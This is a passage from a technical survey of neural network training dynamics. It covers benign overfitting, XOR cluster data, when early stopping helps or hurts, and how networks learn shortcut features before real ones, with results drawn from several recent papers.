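where β_+ and β_− are the least-squares fits to the points with β·x ≥ 0 and β·x < 0. Both are close to β, so f is nearly linear. The training loss stays near the noise level, while the error on new data exceeds the unavoidable noise by only about d/n. A network that fitted every noisy label in a fixed dimension would keep an excess error that does not vanish as n grows.

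Boursier and Flammarion tested this with 10,000 neurons and five-dimensional Gaussian inputs, a setup that does not meet all the assumptions. Below about 3,000 samples, the trained network fitted the noise and had a much higher test loss than least squares. With more samples, it no longer fitted every label, and its test loss came close to the noise level. The share of neurons whose cosine with the least-squares direction exceeded 0.9 in absolute value rose from 31% with 500 samples to 91% with 5,000.

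The threshold is high for a problem with only five dimensions. The theorem also covers only a linear target, for which a nearly linear solution is bound to do well. Further experiments with a more complex target, GELU activation or the Adam optimiser gave similar results. Alignment has the same effect here as in the three-point example, where it makes the network fail to fit a V-shaped target.

### A first step that learns only noise

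Early features can also be useless. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used four Gaussian clusters in *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data*. The clusters centred at ±μ_1 have label +1 and those centred at ±μ_2 have label −1, where μ_1 and μ_2 are perpendicular. A small constant fraction of the training labels is wrong. The dimension is so much larger than the number of samples that the training inputs are nearly orthogonal.

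Only the hidden layer trains, from very small weights, with output weights fixed at ±1/√m. Each neuron's first step moves it along its driving vector. Averaged over many neurons with both signs of output weight, the ReLUs combine into a linear function, so the network computes approximately

f(x) ∝ ĝ·x, where ĝ is again the sample average of y x.

When the labels follow an XOR pattern, the population average g = E[yx] is zero, so its estimate from n training examples, ĝ = (1/n)Σ_j y_j x_j, is pure sampling noise. The classifier sign(ĝ·x) still fits every training label, including the incorrect ones, because the inputs are nearly orthogonal and each training input's own term in ĝ·x_i, y_i‖x_i‖²/n, outweighs the sum of the others. Its accuracy on new inputs is about 50%.

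Useful features develop later. Each neuron starts out active on slightly more points from one cluster than from the opposite one. In neurons with positive output weights, this imbalance makes the component along μ_1 or −μ_1 grow steadily, while the component along μ_2 grows much more slowly. In neurons with negative output weights, the roles of μ_1 and μ_2 are swapped. Xu and colleagues prove that test accuracy then approaches 100% while the network still fits the wrong training labels. In their simulation, the neurons had separated into these two groups by step 15. The guarantee ends after √n steps, so it does not cover the end of training.

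### What this does to early stopping

Practitioners often stop training early to prevent a network from fitting noise. In the XOR example, stopping as soon as training accuracy reaches 100% gives a linear classifier that does no better than guessing on new data. A simple solution found early in training can therefore still generalise poorly.

The best time to stop training depends on how strong the signal is. Xu and colleagues point out that earlier work found the opposite result when the same kind of clusters were farther apart. In that work, a network that stopped training early classified clean test data perfectly and did not fit the wrong labels.

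Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, describe another case in which stopping early helps. They studied noisy single-index targets with a non-zero linear part, Gaussian inputs, mean-field scaling and a number of samples proportional to m·d, where m is the width:

- In a time of order one, the network learns the hidden direction, and training and test error fall together.
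- Between that time and a time of order m, the training error falls slowly and the test error stays about the same.
- From a time of order m, the network fits the noise. The test error rises to that of a kernel method with fixed features, so the network has lost the direction it had learned.

Wider networks begin to overfit later, which leaves more time to stop training before they do. Montanari and Urbani derived this account using a method from physics and a Gaussian approximation of the network, and proved only parts of it.

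The single-index and XOR results differ because of how much of ĝ is signal. In the XOR example, g is zero, so ĝ is all noise. In the single-index case, g is not zero, and the noise in ‖ĝ‖² is proportional to d/n, which is only about 0.03 with m = 100 neurons and n = 0.3·m·d samples. Early stopping is likely to help when most of ĝ is signal, but it can still prevent the network from learning slower features, such as the higher products of a staircase.

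### Shortcuts that hold only in the training data

A feature can be a real pattern in the training set and still fail on other data. If most training photographs of cows show grass, a classifier can learn to recognise grass instead of cows. More samples from the same source will not reveal the problem if they also show cows on grass.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed a two-layer ReLU network with both layers trained. The inputs have ±1 coordinates and the label is −x_1 x_2. A third coordinate, x_3, equals the label except in a fraction q of the examples.

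The small-time expansion suggests that the neurons turn towards the shortcut, x_3, first. The vector g has the entry 1 − 2q for x_3, which is 0.8 when q = 0.1, and zeros elsewhere, while x_1 and x_2 appear only in M. Unlike a step in a staircase, the shortcut does not help the network find the next feature, because M g is zero. This is because y x_3 is uncorrelated with x_1 and x_2.

LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that the shortcut's weights grow exponentially fast and then hinder the learning of the real feature. With the logistic loss they use, an example contributes little to the gradient once the network classifies it with a wide margin. At a margin of 5, its contribution is about 1% of what it was at the start. Once the shortcut, x_3, classifies most examples correctly, the gradient is therefore too small to change the weights on the real feature's inputs, x_1 and x_2, by much.

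The main theorem assumes that exceptions to the shortcut are very rare, with their fraction q shrinking faster than 1/log d. After roughly as many steps as the network would need to learn the XOR alone, its accuracy approaches 100% where the shortcut holds and 0% on the exceptions. For constant q, there is only preliminary evidence that the network eventually also learns the XOR, in separate neurons, without forgetting the shortcut.

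These results matter for methods that try to remove shortcuts. Just Train Twice relies on networks learning the shortcut faster, which the theorem supports in this model. Deep Feature Reweighting requires the hidden layer to have learned both features, which is doubtful when examples that contradict the shortcut are very rare.

A network can learn a shortcut before the real feature even if the shortcut is less reliable. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that, in the lazy regime, the network learns the shortcut faster if the shortcut's strength times 2α − 1 exceeds the real feature's strength, where α is the share of examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label. For example, if the shortcut is three times as strong as the real feature and agrees with the label in 80% of examples, the product is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 times the real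 feature's strength, so the network learns the shortcut first.

Experiments on images show the same preference but differ on whether it lasts. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) found that a network trained on handwritten digits coloured to match their class learned colour quickly, and that digit shape became dominant only later. Stopping early would have kept the shortcut. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a case from 2020 in which the preference lasted. Each image combined a handwritten 0 or 1 with a photograph of a car or a truck, and either half was enough to predict the label. The trained networks did not use the photographs at all, and larger models or ensembles did not change this.

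Which feature counts as simple also depends on how the network is built and trained. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) shows that, on similar image pairs, changing only the activation function can shift a network's preference towards either half. This fits with the expansion, in which the activation's derivatives multiply the statistics of the data. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) proves that an idealised version of the Muon optimiser learns all the singular modes of a linear network at the same speed, which removes their usual order. Removing the order does not necessarily help generalisation, because learning faster in this way might also make a network rely more on shortcuts.

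More data can help if it contains exceptions to the shortcut. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, compare learning to compressing the labels into a rule plus corrections. A shortcut that is wrong 10% of the time needs about 0.47 bits of correction per example. A perfect rule that takes 10,000 more bits to describe therefore gives better compression once there are more than about 21,000 examples. In their experiments, networks switched features in the predicted order. In the images of digits and vehicles, the shortcut has no exceptions to correct, so adding more images of the same kind would never make the photographs the better feature to use.
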